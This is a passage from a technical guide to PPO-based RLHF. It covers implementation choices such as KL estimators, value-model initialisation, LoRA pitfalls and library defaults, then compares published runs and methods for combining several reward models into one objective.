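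The reference and reward models are the easiest to move off the GPU because they run only once per batch. Huang and colleagues kept both in CPU memory when they trained their 6.9-billion-parameter policy. The policy and value model can also save memory by sharing one network, with a small extra layer for the values. Sharing changes the algorithm, because the value loss then also alters the policy's weights, and c determines by how much. With separate networks, Schulman and colleagues considered c irrelevant. A team reporting its value of c should therefore also report whether the two networks share weights.

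## Implementation choices that change the result

Two teams can use the same reward model and PPO equations and still train quite different policies. The equations don't specify how to treat a response that never ends, where the value model's weights come from or how to estimate the KL penalty. The fullest public account of these choices is still Huang and colleagues' 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work. The experiment is old by the field's standards, with models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, and some training libraries have since moved away from its settings.

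### The Pythia reproduction

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds for each size. They ran SFT for one epoch on 116,722 human-written summaries and trained the reward models on 92,858 preference pairs. PPO then ran for a million episodes, where an episode is one prompt and one sampled summary. All three stages used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. PPO reused the SFT prompts, going through them about 8.6 times and reshuffling after each pass. OpenAI's paper did not describe this step, so the team guessed it from the size of the dataset.

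The GPT-3.5 judge preferred summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones almost 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies also did better than the 1.3-billion-parameter one that OpenAI released. PPO made summaries longer, and the judge tended to prefer longer ones, but the PPO policies still beat the SFT models among summaries of similar relative length.

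Using GPT-3.5 as the judge may have exaggerated the benefit of size, because the larger policies were trained against reward models that agreed with it more often. The 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of preference pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes.

A later run also found that PPO helps at the smallest model size. According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the manual page for PPO in the TRL library, GPT-4o mini preferred the summaries of a 1-billion-parameter PPO policy 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model it started from. This single run reused the SFT and reward models from the 2024 work, so it tests only the PPO stage.

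Neither experiment shows which details mattered. Huang and colleagues tested only one of their choices, reward whitening, by running PPO with and without it. The other choices are supported by the success of the full set and by arguments about what each one does.

### Where a response ends

Huang and colleagues gave padding its own token so that the end token would count towards the SFT loss, and their final policies learned to end their summaries. If a team leaves the end token out of the loss, responses run on to the length limit. TRL logs the number of end tokens in each batch, which makes the problem easy to spot.

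During PPO, their code sampled exactly 53 tokens for every prompt, cut the response at the first end token and filled the rest with padding. If a response had no end token, the code replaced its score with −1. This discourages unfinished summaries and avoids using a meaningless score.

Libraries now handle unfinished responses differently. TRL subtracts a fixed penalty from the score only if the user sets one. The *RL Training Guide* for OpenRLHF, another open training library, describes a coefficient that adjusts the score. A coefficient between 0 and 1 multiplies the score, and a negative coefficient replaces it. The table shows the reward for two unfinished responses.

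| Rule | Original score 3 | Original score −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Subtract 1 | 2 | −5 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Replace with −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Multiplying the score of an unfinished response to penalise it is a bad choice with most learned reward models. Halving a score of −4, for example, raises it to −2, so the policy gains by not finishing a poor response. Multiplying works as intended only when scores can't be negative, as with a maths checker. Subtracting a penalty always lowers the reward, but the reward still depends on the unfinished response's original score, which has no clear meaning. In the 2024 experiment that score was usually low, because the reward models' outputs before the end token were almost always negative. Another reward model may behave differently, so replacing the score is safer, provided the replacement is well below the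 scores of ordinary finished responses.

### Dropout and temperature

Dropout disturbs PPO's ratios and also makes the policy's outputs differ from the reference model's at the start of the run, even though the two models are identical then. Huang and colleagues disabled it in SFT and reward model training too, for consistency. LoRA adapters, which are small trainable add-ons to the model, often have their own dropout setting that a team has to turn off separately.

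Temperature controls the randomness of sampling. The software divides the model's raw outputs by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so values below 1 favour likely tokens. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a token has a probability of 1% and the only alternative has 99%. At 0.7, the software samples the unlikely token about once in 710 attempts instead of once in 100. A low temperature gives cleaner text but fewer chances to discover that an unusual token leads to a better score.

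The 2024 runs used a temperature of 0.7, but the team did not compare it with other values. TRL still defaults to 0.7, whereas verl defaults to 1.0, according to its *训练配置参数与指标说明* ("Training configuration parameters and metrics", updated in July 2026). For validation, verl uses a temperature of 0, which means always taking the most likely token, so its validation scores are not directly comparable with its training scores.

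The training code has to apply the sampling temperature when it computes log-probabilities. If it samples at 0.7 but computes all log-probabilities at 1, the ratios still start at 1 and nothing looks wrong, but the samples come from a different distribution from the one PPO is updating. A team can detect this by comparing the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens with the average per-token entropy computed from the full set of probabilities. The two should be about equal. If the first is clearly lower, the sampler is choosing likely tokens more often than the training code's probabilities imply.

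### Starting the value model

Huang and colleagues initialized the value model with the reward model's weights, as OpenAI had done. They cite earlier research suggesting that this improves the first policy updates and reduces drift. But for one summary that scored 0.65, the reward model's outputs at the first few tokens ranged from −4.47 to −7.04. A value model starting from those weights would predict very low returns at those tokens, so an ordinary score would produce a large positive advantage.

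A downloaded reward model may not be usable in this way, because the value model has to read the policy's tokens and the reward model may have a different tokenizer. The alternative is to start from the SFT model with a new output layer. *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, NVIDIA's guide to its newer library, similarly starts the value model from the same model as the policy. It also offers a warm-up period in which only the value model trains, with ten steps as an example. OpenRLHF and verl have the same option, though verl turns it off by default. NVIDIA's guide gives no comparison showing how much a warm-up helps.

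The useful number to watch is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − Var(return − prediction) / Var(return)

Explained variance measures how well the value model predicts the return, which is its training target. A value near 1 means good predictions, and 0 means they are no better than a constant. If explained variance is around 0 or negative when the policy starts training, a longer warm-up is probably worthwhile. Explained variance ignores constant errors and can still equal 1 when every prediction is too low by 5, so the team should also compare the average prediction with the average return.

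### Whitening rewards and advantages

PPO code often whitens the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In the three-token example from the previous section, the advantages were 0.366, 0.285 and 0.205. Whitening those three alone would give 1.23, −0.01 and −1.22, so the last token would become less likely even though the response did better than expected. A real batch has thousands of tokens, but the update still favors tokens whose advantages are above the batch average. Multiplying all the rewards and values by ten would not change the whitened advantages, so the size of the update depends less on the reward model's scale.

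Reward whitening rescales the per-token rewards, including the KL penalties, before the code computes advantages. Huang and colleagues made it optional. In their comparison, whitening lowered the policies' win rate and made their summaries shorter. At similar summary lengths, the policies did about equally well with and without it, so the lower win rate seems to come mostly from the shorter summaries.

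The code suggests a reason for the shorter summaries, although the team does not give one. It subtracts the mean m, divides by the standard deviation s and then adds the mean back:

r′ = (r − m)/s + m

A token with no reward therefore ends up with m·(1 − 1/s) instead of zero. Suppose every response in a batch has 35 tokens and a score of 3, and the KL penalties are negligible. Then m is 0.086 and s is 0.50, so each ordinary token gets −0.086 and the last one gets 5.9. Each extra token lowers the total reward, and a response that is five tokens longer loses 0.43. If the average score were negative, extra tokens would raise the total instead. This assumes that the code leaves padding at zero, because otherwise the penalty would apply to the same number of positions in every response.

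OpenRLHF's reward normalisation option rescales the raw scores with a running mean and standard deviation but leaves the KL penalty unchanged, which changes the effective strength of β. Reporting only that a run used "normalised rewards" is therefore not enough to reproduce it.

### Fixed or adaptive β

To bring different seeds to a similar KL, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β after each batch with this rule:

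β ← β·(1 + 0.1·clip(KL/target − 1, −0.2, 0.2))

β rises by up to 2% per batch when the KL divergence is above the target and falls by up to 2% when it is below. Halving β takes at least 35 batches, so the rule responds slowly to a sudden change. Different seeds end up with similar KL but different β, so they were optimising different objectives by the end.

The 2024 reproduction fixed β at 0.05, and most seeds worked well, apart from two over-optimised runs at the smallest size. A fixed β is simpler for reproduction, but an adaptive β is useful for comparing policies at the same KL.

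A KL target needs a unit, such as nats per token or nats per response. Haque and colleagues describe theirs as 6 nats per token. At that KL, sampled tokens would typically be about 400 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Their policies almost certainly stayed much closer, since their perplexities remained within 15% of the SFT models'. If the target really was per token, β would have fallen throughout the run until the penalty hardly mattered. A target of 6 nats per response would be far stricter. verl lists a default target of 0.1 without a unit.

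### The KL estimator

Libraries offer three formulas for estimating the KL divergence from sampled tokens. With k = log(π/ρ), the gap between the policy and the reference model at a token, they are

- k1 = k
- k2 = k²/2
- k3 = e⁻ᵏ − 1 + k

On average, k1 and k3 equal the true KL divergence, and k2 is close to it when the two models are similar. k2 and k3 are never negative, unlike k1, so their logs look smoother. The best estimator for logging may not be the best for training, because PPO follows the gradient of the penalty, not its value.

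For example, suppose there are two possible tokens. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, so the true KL divergence is 0.0201. If the policy's probability of the first token is p = σ(θ), the KL rises by 0.0973 per unit of θ, and a correct penalty should push θ back with a gradient of that size. When the penalty is part of the reward, its gradient is the average of the KL estimate times ∇log π. When the penalty is a separate term in the loss, its gradient is the average gradient of the estimate.

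| Estimator | Average value | Pull as part of the reward | Pull as a loss term |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.0201 | 0.0973 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.0199 | −0.0020 | 0.0973 |
| k3 | 0.0201 | −0.0027 | 0.1000 |

Only k1 works properly in the reward. In this example, k2 and k3 barely pull on the policy, and they pull in the wrong direction. In a longer response, an earlier token still gets the right average penalty for what follows it, but each token's own penalty is wrong. In the loss, k1 contributes only noise, k2 is correct, and k3 is close to correct while the policy stays near the reference model.

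This agrees with OpenRLHF's advice to use k1 in the reward and k2 or k3 in the loss. TRL also defaults to k1 but allows k3, which it describes as apparently the better estimator. That description is fair for measuring KL, but switching to k3 would weaken the penalty. The logged KL would look less noisy while the policy drifted further than expected for the chosen β.

### LoRA and two failures in small models

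Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by freezing a weight matrix W₀ and training a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank r of 16, A and B together have 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the full matrix. The gradients and optimiser data shrink accordingly. LoRA also makes a separate reference model unnecessary, because the code can switch the adapter off to recover the original weights. This works only if those weights are the SFT model. If SFT also used an adapter and PPO continues training it, switching it off gives the model from before SFT, and the KL penalty pulls the policy towards that model instead of the SFT model.

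Haque and colleagues found that in some versions of the standard software, the PPO code marked the SFT adapter's weights as not trainable. The run sampled responses and computed losses as usual, but the policy never changed. They fixed this by merging the SFT adapter into the model's weights, using the merged model as the reference, and attaching a new adapter for PPO.

In a test on Pythia-70M with simple stories, passing the SFT adapter directly to the trainer gave a reward change of exactly zero. Manually making the adapter's weights trainable, without a reference model, caused a crash in the first minibatch. Only the run with the full set of fixes completed all 250 steps. Its average score barely changed, so a team can't tell from a flat score whether its adapter is frozen or PPO isn't helping.

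Comparing the weights is a much better test. The team copies the trainable weights, runs one update and checks that they have changed. Three details can make this test misleading:

- A new adapter usually starts with B at zero and A random. The first gradient changes only B, because A's gradient is multiplied by B. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever learn.
- If the learning rate warms up from zero, the first update may change nothing, so the team should check again after the second.
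- Weights stored only in bfloat16 may be too coarse to change. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. Adam's typical step at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ is 40 times smaller than that, so the new weight rounds back to the old one. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights avoids this.

The second failure was numerical. When Haque and colleagues used bfloat16 for models with fewer than 200 million parameters, they saw probability ratios above a million in the first steps. They attributed this to subtracting two similar log-probabilities at low precision, and fixed it by running all of PPO in 32-bit precision. They also skipped any minibatch with an average ratio above 5.

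Rounding in the subtraction can't be the whole explanation. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 stores numbers in steps of 1/16, so rounding two log-probabilities of that size could change their ratio by about 6% at most. For the ratio to reach a million, the log-probabilities would have to differ by 13.8. Overflow doesn't explain it either, because bfloat16 can represent numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸. The errors may have built up earlier in the network, or the fixes may have changed something else that was the cause, since the experiment did not test precision separately. Still, a 6% error is large relative to a 20% clipping range, and computing log-probabilities in 32 bits adds little computation. Huang and colleagues trained their larger models with bfloat16 in mixed precision, which keeps some of the work in 32 bits.

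Haque and colleagues' formula also compares the policy with the SFT model, whereas PPO's ratio should compare it with the policy that sampled the batch. If their code follows this formula, clipping would have discouraged the policy from moving its probabilities more than 20% from the SFT model's over the whole run. This might partly explain why eleven of their fifteen configurations showed no clear change.

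The other check is that every ratio is exactly 1 before the first update on a batch. Different padding or batch sizes can cause tiny deviations, and separate software for sampling and training can cause larger ones. Checking the smallest and largest ratios catches errors that cancel out in the mean. On the first batch of the run, every gap from the reference model should also be 0. If the ratios are 1 but the gaps are not 0, the code has probably loaded the wrong reference model.

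Whether LoRA trains as good a policy as full training is a separate question. These experiments don't answer it, because every run used LoRA.

### Settings from published runs

The table compares three sets of runs with published results to two example configurations from library developers. OpenRLHF's example is a complete command for training Llama 3 8B against a ready-made reward model. NVIDIA's example is for maths problems and uses a program to check the answers. Where a command leaves out a setting, the table gives the library's documented default. A dash means the source gives no value.

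| Setting | Huang and colleagues | Hugging Face rerun | Haque and colleagues | OpenRLHF example | NVIDIA example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B | 1B | 70M–410M | 8B | – |
| Responses in total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 | Open-ended |
| Responses per batch | 512 | 64 per GPU | 32 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | – | 1 | 4 |
| Policy learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
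| Value learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| β | 0.05 | 0.05 | Adaptive | 0.01 | 0 |
| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Policy clipping range | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 down, 0.28 up |
| Value clipping range | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Response limit, in tokens | 53 | 53 | – | 1,024 | 14,336 |

How far the policy moves from the reference model depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as β. β is five times smaller in the OpenRLHF example than in the 2024 runs, but the OpenRLHF policy may still stay close to its starting point, mainly because it gets fewer updates at a lower learning rate. The 2024 runs made about 7,800 updates (1,953 batches with four passes each). The OpenRLHF command splits each batch of 1,024 into eight minibatches and goes through them once, so it makes about 780 updates, at a sixth of the learning rate. Adam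 changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so the 2024 runs could move each weight more than 50 times as far.

NVIDIA's β of 0 is reasonable with a correct checker, because the policy has no scoring errors to exploit. Using β = 0 with a learned reward model would be risky.

### The same settings in different libraries

PPO has moved to the experimental part of Hugging Face's TRL library. According to Hugging Face's *Experimental*, anything there may change or disappear in any release without notice. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* lists the stable trainers as SFT, preference optimisation, reward modelling and two simpler reinforcement learning algorithms, RLOO and GRPO.

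Older tutorials may not work either. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an older PPO trainer that had the same class name as the current one but took different arguments and no reward model. OpenRLHF still supports PPO, but it renamed its command-line options in version 0.10.2, and the old names no longer work. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* has a table for converting them. It also notes that OpenRLHF's PPO trainer does not support LoRA. TRL and verl both support LoRA with PPO.

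The defaults differ in ways that change the algorithm. The last column shows NVIDIA's example configuration, which turns on some options that are off by default in the library.

| Setting | TRL | OpenRLHF | verl | NeMo RL example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | Off | Off |
| λ | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | – | 1 | 4 |
| Policy clipping range | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 down, 0.28 up |
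| Value clipping range | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | – | 1 | – |

A run described as "PPO with a clipping range of 0.2, no discounting and otherwise default settings" has a KL penalty and makes four passes over each batch in TRL, but has no KL penalty and makes one pass in verl. The optimal policy in TRL therefore balances the score against distance from the reference model, while the one in verl only maximises the score. The two libraries also spread credit for the score differently, because λ is 0.95 in TRL and 1 in verl.

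Copying the numbers explicitly is not always enough. verl has one setting for β and another that controls whether the reward includes the KL penalty, and the second is off by default. A team that copies β = 0.05 from TRL but does not enable the second setting will train without the penalty. The clearest sign is that the per-token rewards are exactly zero everywhere except at the last token.

Run length is often given in episodes, but the definition of an episode varies. In TRL, an episode is one response, so the 2024 runs had a million episodes each. In OpenRLHF, an episode is one pass through all the prompts, so the same run would have about 8.6. However, OpenRLHF's RL training guide defines an episode as one batch of prompts, which would make it 1,953. The total number of sampled responses is safer to report.

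Libraries also differ in how they average the loss. verl's default gives every token equal weight, so in a batch with one 10-token response and one 90-token response, the longer one gets 90% of the weight. OpenRLHF has the same default but can also give each response equal weight, which would make the split 50–50.

These differences are common enough that the manual for another library, Trinity-RFT, has a page called *Align configuration with veRL* that translates verl's settings into its own. A translation table helps match the names of settings, but the best test is to run the same small batch through both libraries. If the rewards, advantages and losses match for a few responses of different lengths, including an unfinished one, the two configurations probably describe the same algorithm.

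## Training against several reward models at once

A single overall score fixes the balance between caution and helpfulness, so a team can't adjust it. Researchers who want that control often download a separate reward model for each quality and run PPO against a combination of the scores. *Rewards-in-Context* (2024), for instance, uses three published reward models to score a chat assistant's helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Combining several reward models that score the same quality is meant to make the score harder to exploit.

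An extra reward model adds little compute. In the earlier compute comparison for 7-billion-parameter networks, each frozen network took 1 of the 29 units of work, and the reward models used in these studies are often much smaller. Each reward model still needs its own tokeniser and chat template. No single reward model predicts the combined score, so it is simpler to start the value model from the SFT model.

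### The weighted sum and its scale problem

The usual combination is a weighted sum:

r(x,y) = w₁·r₁(x,y) + w₂·r₂(x,y), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) puts this sum into the standard objective and leaves the KL penalty unchanged, so the rest of the PPO code stays the same.

The weights multiply scores with arbitrary scales, so they don't by themselves determine how much each model contributes. Suppose two models' scores are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. With weights of 0.5 each, they contribute variances of (0.5 × 4)² = 4 and (0.5 × 0.5)² = 0.0625, so the first model supplies about 98% of the total variance. Equal contributions would require weights of about 0.11 and 0.89.

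*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how this affects GRPO. When the scores are uncorrelated, each score's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. In the example, this gives 0.99 for the first model and 0.12 for the second. GRPO rescales the scores only after adding them, so the imbalance remains. Whitening the advantages in PPO doesn't remove it either, because that also happens after the scores are added.

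The weaker score can even fall. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that after a small update of size η, the average of score m changes by approximately

η·E[ Cov(rₘ, r) ]

where r is the weighted sum, the covariance is over responses to one prompt and the expectation is over prompts. For the second score,

Cov(r₂, r) = w₁·Cov(r₁, r₂) + w₂·Var(r₂)

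If the two scores in the example have a correlation of −0.2, the covariance is 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.25 = −0.075, so the update raises the sum and lowers the second score. This happens whenever the correlation is below −0.125. If both scores had a standard deviation of 1, the covariance would be 0.5 × (1 + correlation), which is positive unless the scores are exact opposites. Some apparent conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness may therefore be scaling mistakes.

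### Standardising before or during training

The simplest fix is to standardise each score with a mean and standard deviation from SFT samples, as for a single reward model, and freeze those constants. A wrong scale for a single reward model is equivalent to a different β, but when there are two, a wrong scale for one of them changes which responses score highest, and no value of β corrects that.

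The standard deviation should be the typical one among responses to the same prompt. Harmlessness scores, for example, may vary mostly between prompts, because nearly every response to an innocent question is harmless. Suppose two scores each have a total variance of 1, and 60% of that variance is within prompts for the first but only 10% for the second. If the scores are uncorrelated and weighted equally, the first accounts for 86% of the variance that PPO can learn from.

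The alternative is to standardise during training. Ichihara and colleagues do this separately for each reward and each group of responses to the same prompt:

A = Σᵢ (rᵢ − mean of rᵢ in the group) / (standard deviation of rᵢ in the group)

They tested it by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the policy avoided difficult Japanese by paraphrasing the text in English, which got a readability score of 0.99. With separate standardisation, readability was 0.69 and accuracy 0.66. GPT-4o mini compared each policy with the starting model. The policy trained with separate standardisation had a win rate of 68.8%, and the one trained with ordinary GRPO had 35.6%.

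*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea, then rescales the summed advantages across the batch. Without the rescaling, training sometimes failed to converge. Most of the paper's rewards come from programs, where any difference in score is real. With a learned reward model, standardising within a group can amplify noise. In a group of two, scores of 1.00 and 1.01 end up exactly as far apart as scores of 0 and 3. PPO also usually samples one response per prompt, so it would have to use the standard deviation of a whole batch, which includes the variation between prompts.

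Frozen normalisation constants are better for comparing runs because they keep learning curves and final averages on the same scale. The balance between the scores can still drift as their spreads change. Standardising during training restores the balance at every batch, but if the spread of helpfulness scores shrinks to a quarter, the same gap in helpfulness counts four times as much as before. Two seeds whose spreads shrink at different rates then maximise different objectives, much as they would with an adaptive β. A team repeating someone else's run should reuse the published constants, since recomputing them on its own SFT model changes the objective.

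Standardising the scores doesn't make β comparable across weights, though. With equal weights and a correlation of −0.5, the standard deviation of the weighted sum is 0.5, so β = 0.05 restrains the policy as much as β = 0.1 would with a single score. Policies trained with balanced weights therefore tend to stay closer to the SFT model than those trained on one score.

### One run per weighting, or one run per reward

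The direct method, usually called multi-objective RLHF, does a full PPO run for each set of weights. If the weights are nonnegative, sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, this takes 11 runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, introduced a cheaper procedure. They run PPO once per reward, always from the same SFT model, and then average the trained weights:

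θ(λ) = (1 − λ)·θ₁ + λ·θ₂

Changing λ gives a new policy without further training. *Rewards-in-Context* reports 1,477 GPU hours for five weighted-sum runs and 623 for the two runs that averaging needs. Each run takes about the same number of GPU hours, so the saving comes entirely from doing fewer runs. The weighted-sum runs with weights of 0 and 1 are also the two single-reward runs, so a team that has trained all five can try averaging with little compute beyond what evaluation needs.

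Rame and colleagues' language experiments follow the two-stage recipe closely. They started from LLaMA-7B with LoRA adapters fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, and downloaded all their reward models from Hugging Face. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and another scored faithfulness to the source. For technical answers, film reviews and assistant responses, the reward models all scored general answer quality but differed in architecture and training.

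PPO ran in the TRL library with LoRA, a learning rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 128. The value of β was 0.05 for summaries and 0.2 for everything else. Most of these settings came from an existing TRL example. The response length was drawn at random between 16 and 32 tokens. Several of the published summaries end mid-sentence, so the reward models probably scored many unfinished texts.

On every language task with two rewards, the averaged policies scored above the straight line between the two specialists and close to the policy trained on the average of the two rewards. For the two summarisation tasks, Rame and colleagues compared whole sets of policies by the area between each set and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The area for weighted-sum PPO was about 7% smaller than for weight averaging on news articles (0.340 against 0.367) and about 1% larger on Reddit posts (1.186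 against 1.176), which is too little evidence to rank the two methods. These scores also come from the reward models that PPO had maximised, so they are not independent judgements of quality.

### Why the shared starting point matters

The formula for the optimal policy helps explain why averaging can work. With the same reference model ρ and the same β, the optimum for the weighted sum is proportional to

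ρ·exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β) = (ρ·exp(r₁/β))^w₁ · (ρ·exp(r₂/β))^w₂

because the weights sum to 1. The right-hand side combines the two single-reward optima, so averaging their log-probabilities for whole responses and rescaling gives exactly the optimum for the weighted sum.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses that are equally likely under the SFT model. Response A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.7 on both. At β = 0.2:

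| Policy | A | B | C | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimum for helpfulness | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Optimum for harmlessness | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| Log-probabilities averaged | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| One specialist picked by coin toss | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

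Averaging the specialists' log-probabilities makes the compromise, C, the most likely response, although it is not the most likely under either specialist alone. Choosing a specialist by coin toss mostly produces A or B.

Averaging weights differs from averaging log-probabilities, but Rame and colleagues show that it approximates averaging the networks' outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the two sets of weights. Starting both training runs from the same SFT model keeps that distance small. Two networks trained from separate random starts may compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their weights usually produces a network that performs badly. The method still worked when Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training in two tasks. Even when the weights are close, the result only approximates the optimum,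 because a language model's probabilities sum to one at each token, not just over whole responses.

The method works less well when the rewards conflict, since the specialists' weights then move further apart. Rame and colleagues bound the loss in a simplified case where each reward is a quadratic function of the weights. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures across all the weights. If the two rewards matter equally and each specialist scores 1 higher than the other on its own reward, averaging loses at most 0.03 when M is 2 and 0.17 when M is 10. In their image-captioning experiments, averaging did better than weighted-sum training for similar rewards and worse for a pair that included an outlier.

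LoRA adds a detail that another team needs to know. The adapter's correction is a product, B·A, and averaging the two A matrices and the two B matrices separately gives

¼·(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

instead of ½·(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). The cross terms can be meaningless, especially if each run started with its own random A. Merging each adapter into the full weights before averaging avoids this.

### Reading a Pareto front

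One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. In the table, the policy at (0.62, 0.62) dominates both the SFT model and the coin toss. It neither dominates nor is dominated by either specialist, so the front consists of that policy and the two specialists. The true front is unknown for a real language model, so the fronts plotted in papers show the best policies that were trained.

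Trying more weights can make a front look better. A common summary of a front is the area of all score pairs that at least one policy matches or beats, with a larger area being better. For the three policies on the front in the example, this area is 0.46. Adding the optima for weights of 0.25 and 0.75 increases it to 0.55, although the method is the same. *Rewards-in-Context* plots five weightings for weighted-sum PPO, but uses steps of 0.1 for its own method and weight averaging. The closer spacing is enough to make those two fronts look more complete.

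The choice of checkpoint matters just as much. Zhou and colleagues tested every model every 0.1 epochs and plotted only the points that were on a front. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each test result has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest-scoring checkpoint will look about 0.037 better than it is. Choosing checkpoints on one set of prompts and reporting scores on another removes this bias. Even without noise, the choice between the best and the last checkpoint can decide a result. In one of Lu and Jiang's experiments, accuracy peaked at 0.50 and ended at 0.36. *GPDPO* (2026) documents its rules for reporting checkpoints along with its hyperparameters, and other papers could do the same.

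Keeping only the undominated points from several seeds causes the same bias, because it selects the lucky runs. Results from a single seed are no more reliable. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, reduced the fall in accuracy from 0.14 to 0.04 in a single-run comparison, but only from 0.149 to 0.101 over three seeds with the best of four settings.

A plot of two scores also does not show how far each policy has moved from the SFT model. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat KL as a third objective and plot each score against it. Fronts measured on different prompts are not comparable. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) examines whether the prompts themselves also limit how far a front can extend.

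### PPO as a baseline in later work

Most later papers include weighted-sum PPO to show that a new method beats it, and they usually tune PPO less thoroughly than the new method. *Rewards-in-Context* proposes a method that adds the desired scores to the prompt and uses only supervised training. The paper lists one PPO configuration for both its text tasks (β = 0.2, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, one epoch, and an 8-bit Llama 2 7B with LoRA). It tests its own method with zero, one and two rounds of extra data, with several ways of turning preferences into target scores, and with and without two other components. It describes how its own method normalises scores but gives no such rule for the PPO sum, so it's unclear what a weight of 0.5 meant in that sum.

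The methods also started from different models, PPO from an SFT model and the new method from the base model. In the summarisation task, SFT had lowered the faithfulness score and neither PPO procedure could recover it, so the new method's advantage there may come partly from skipping SFT. The experiment is more informative as a comparison of the two PPO procedures, because they shared a starting point and settings. Weighted-sum PPO consistently did better than weight averaging on the assistant tasks, unlike in Rame and colleagues' work, probably because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more than two measures of general quality do.

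Zhou and colleagues give PPO a fairer test, comparing it with their method, MODPO, at β = 0.1 and β = 0.5 with the same weights. MODPO extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without sampling responses. MODPO has the same theoretical optimum as weighted-sum PPO. On safety prompts with simulated preferences, MODPO was generally better for helpfulness and PPO slightly better for harmlessness, possibly because refusing to answer is an easy way to be harmless. MODPO's saving in compute is clearer than any difference in quality, as it took 4.0 GPU hours per model and PPO took 13.8.

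*LLMdoctor* (2026) and *VC-Soup* (2026) both average models trained with DPO, so their averaging results are not evidence about averaging PPO policies. *LLMdoctor* calls its averaging baseline Reward Soups, which can be misleading. It gives the learning rate and β for the DPO models, but describes its separate PPO baseline only as using a combined reward with adjustable weights. In *VC-Soup*, plain averaging scored 1.62 for helpfulness and −0.01 for harmlessness, while averaging models trained on pairs chosen for consistency between the two values scored 2.20 and 0.57. The paper describes plain averaging as failing on harmlessness, but −0.01 is a large improvement on the helpfulness specialist's −2.56, and a learned score just below zero has no special meaning.

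Direct optimisation of the weighted sum remains hard to beat when the model is used without a later selection step. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to do well when a reward model later picks the best of several responses. The model beats standard weighted-sum training on helpfulness and harmlessness only when that selection step is used.

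### What recent work finds about conflicting objectives

Even when the rewards are sensibly scaled, the weights may not produce the intended priorities. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to raise than another, the policy often focuses on the easy one regardless of the weights. To address this, they give the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold, and zero otherwise. If the easy reward comes from a learned reward model, the value used in place of zero should be well below that model's normal range, as for unfinished responses.

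Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, argue that a weighted sum can miss updates that would improve every objective. Their method adjusts the combined gradient towards the objectives it serves worst, but limits the adjustment so that an objective with a small weight can't dominate the update. They apply it to DPO-style losses and compare it with other methods that don't use reward models, so it remains untested against PPO.

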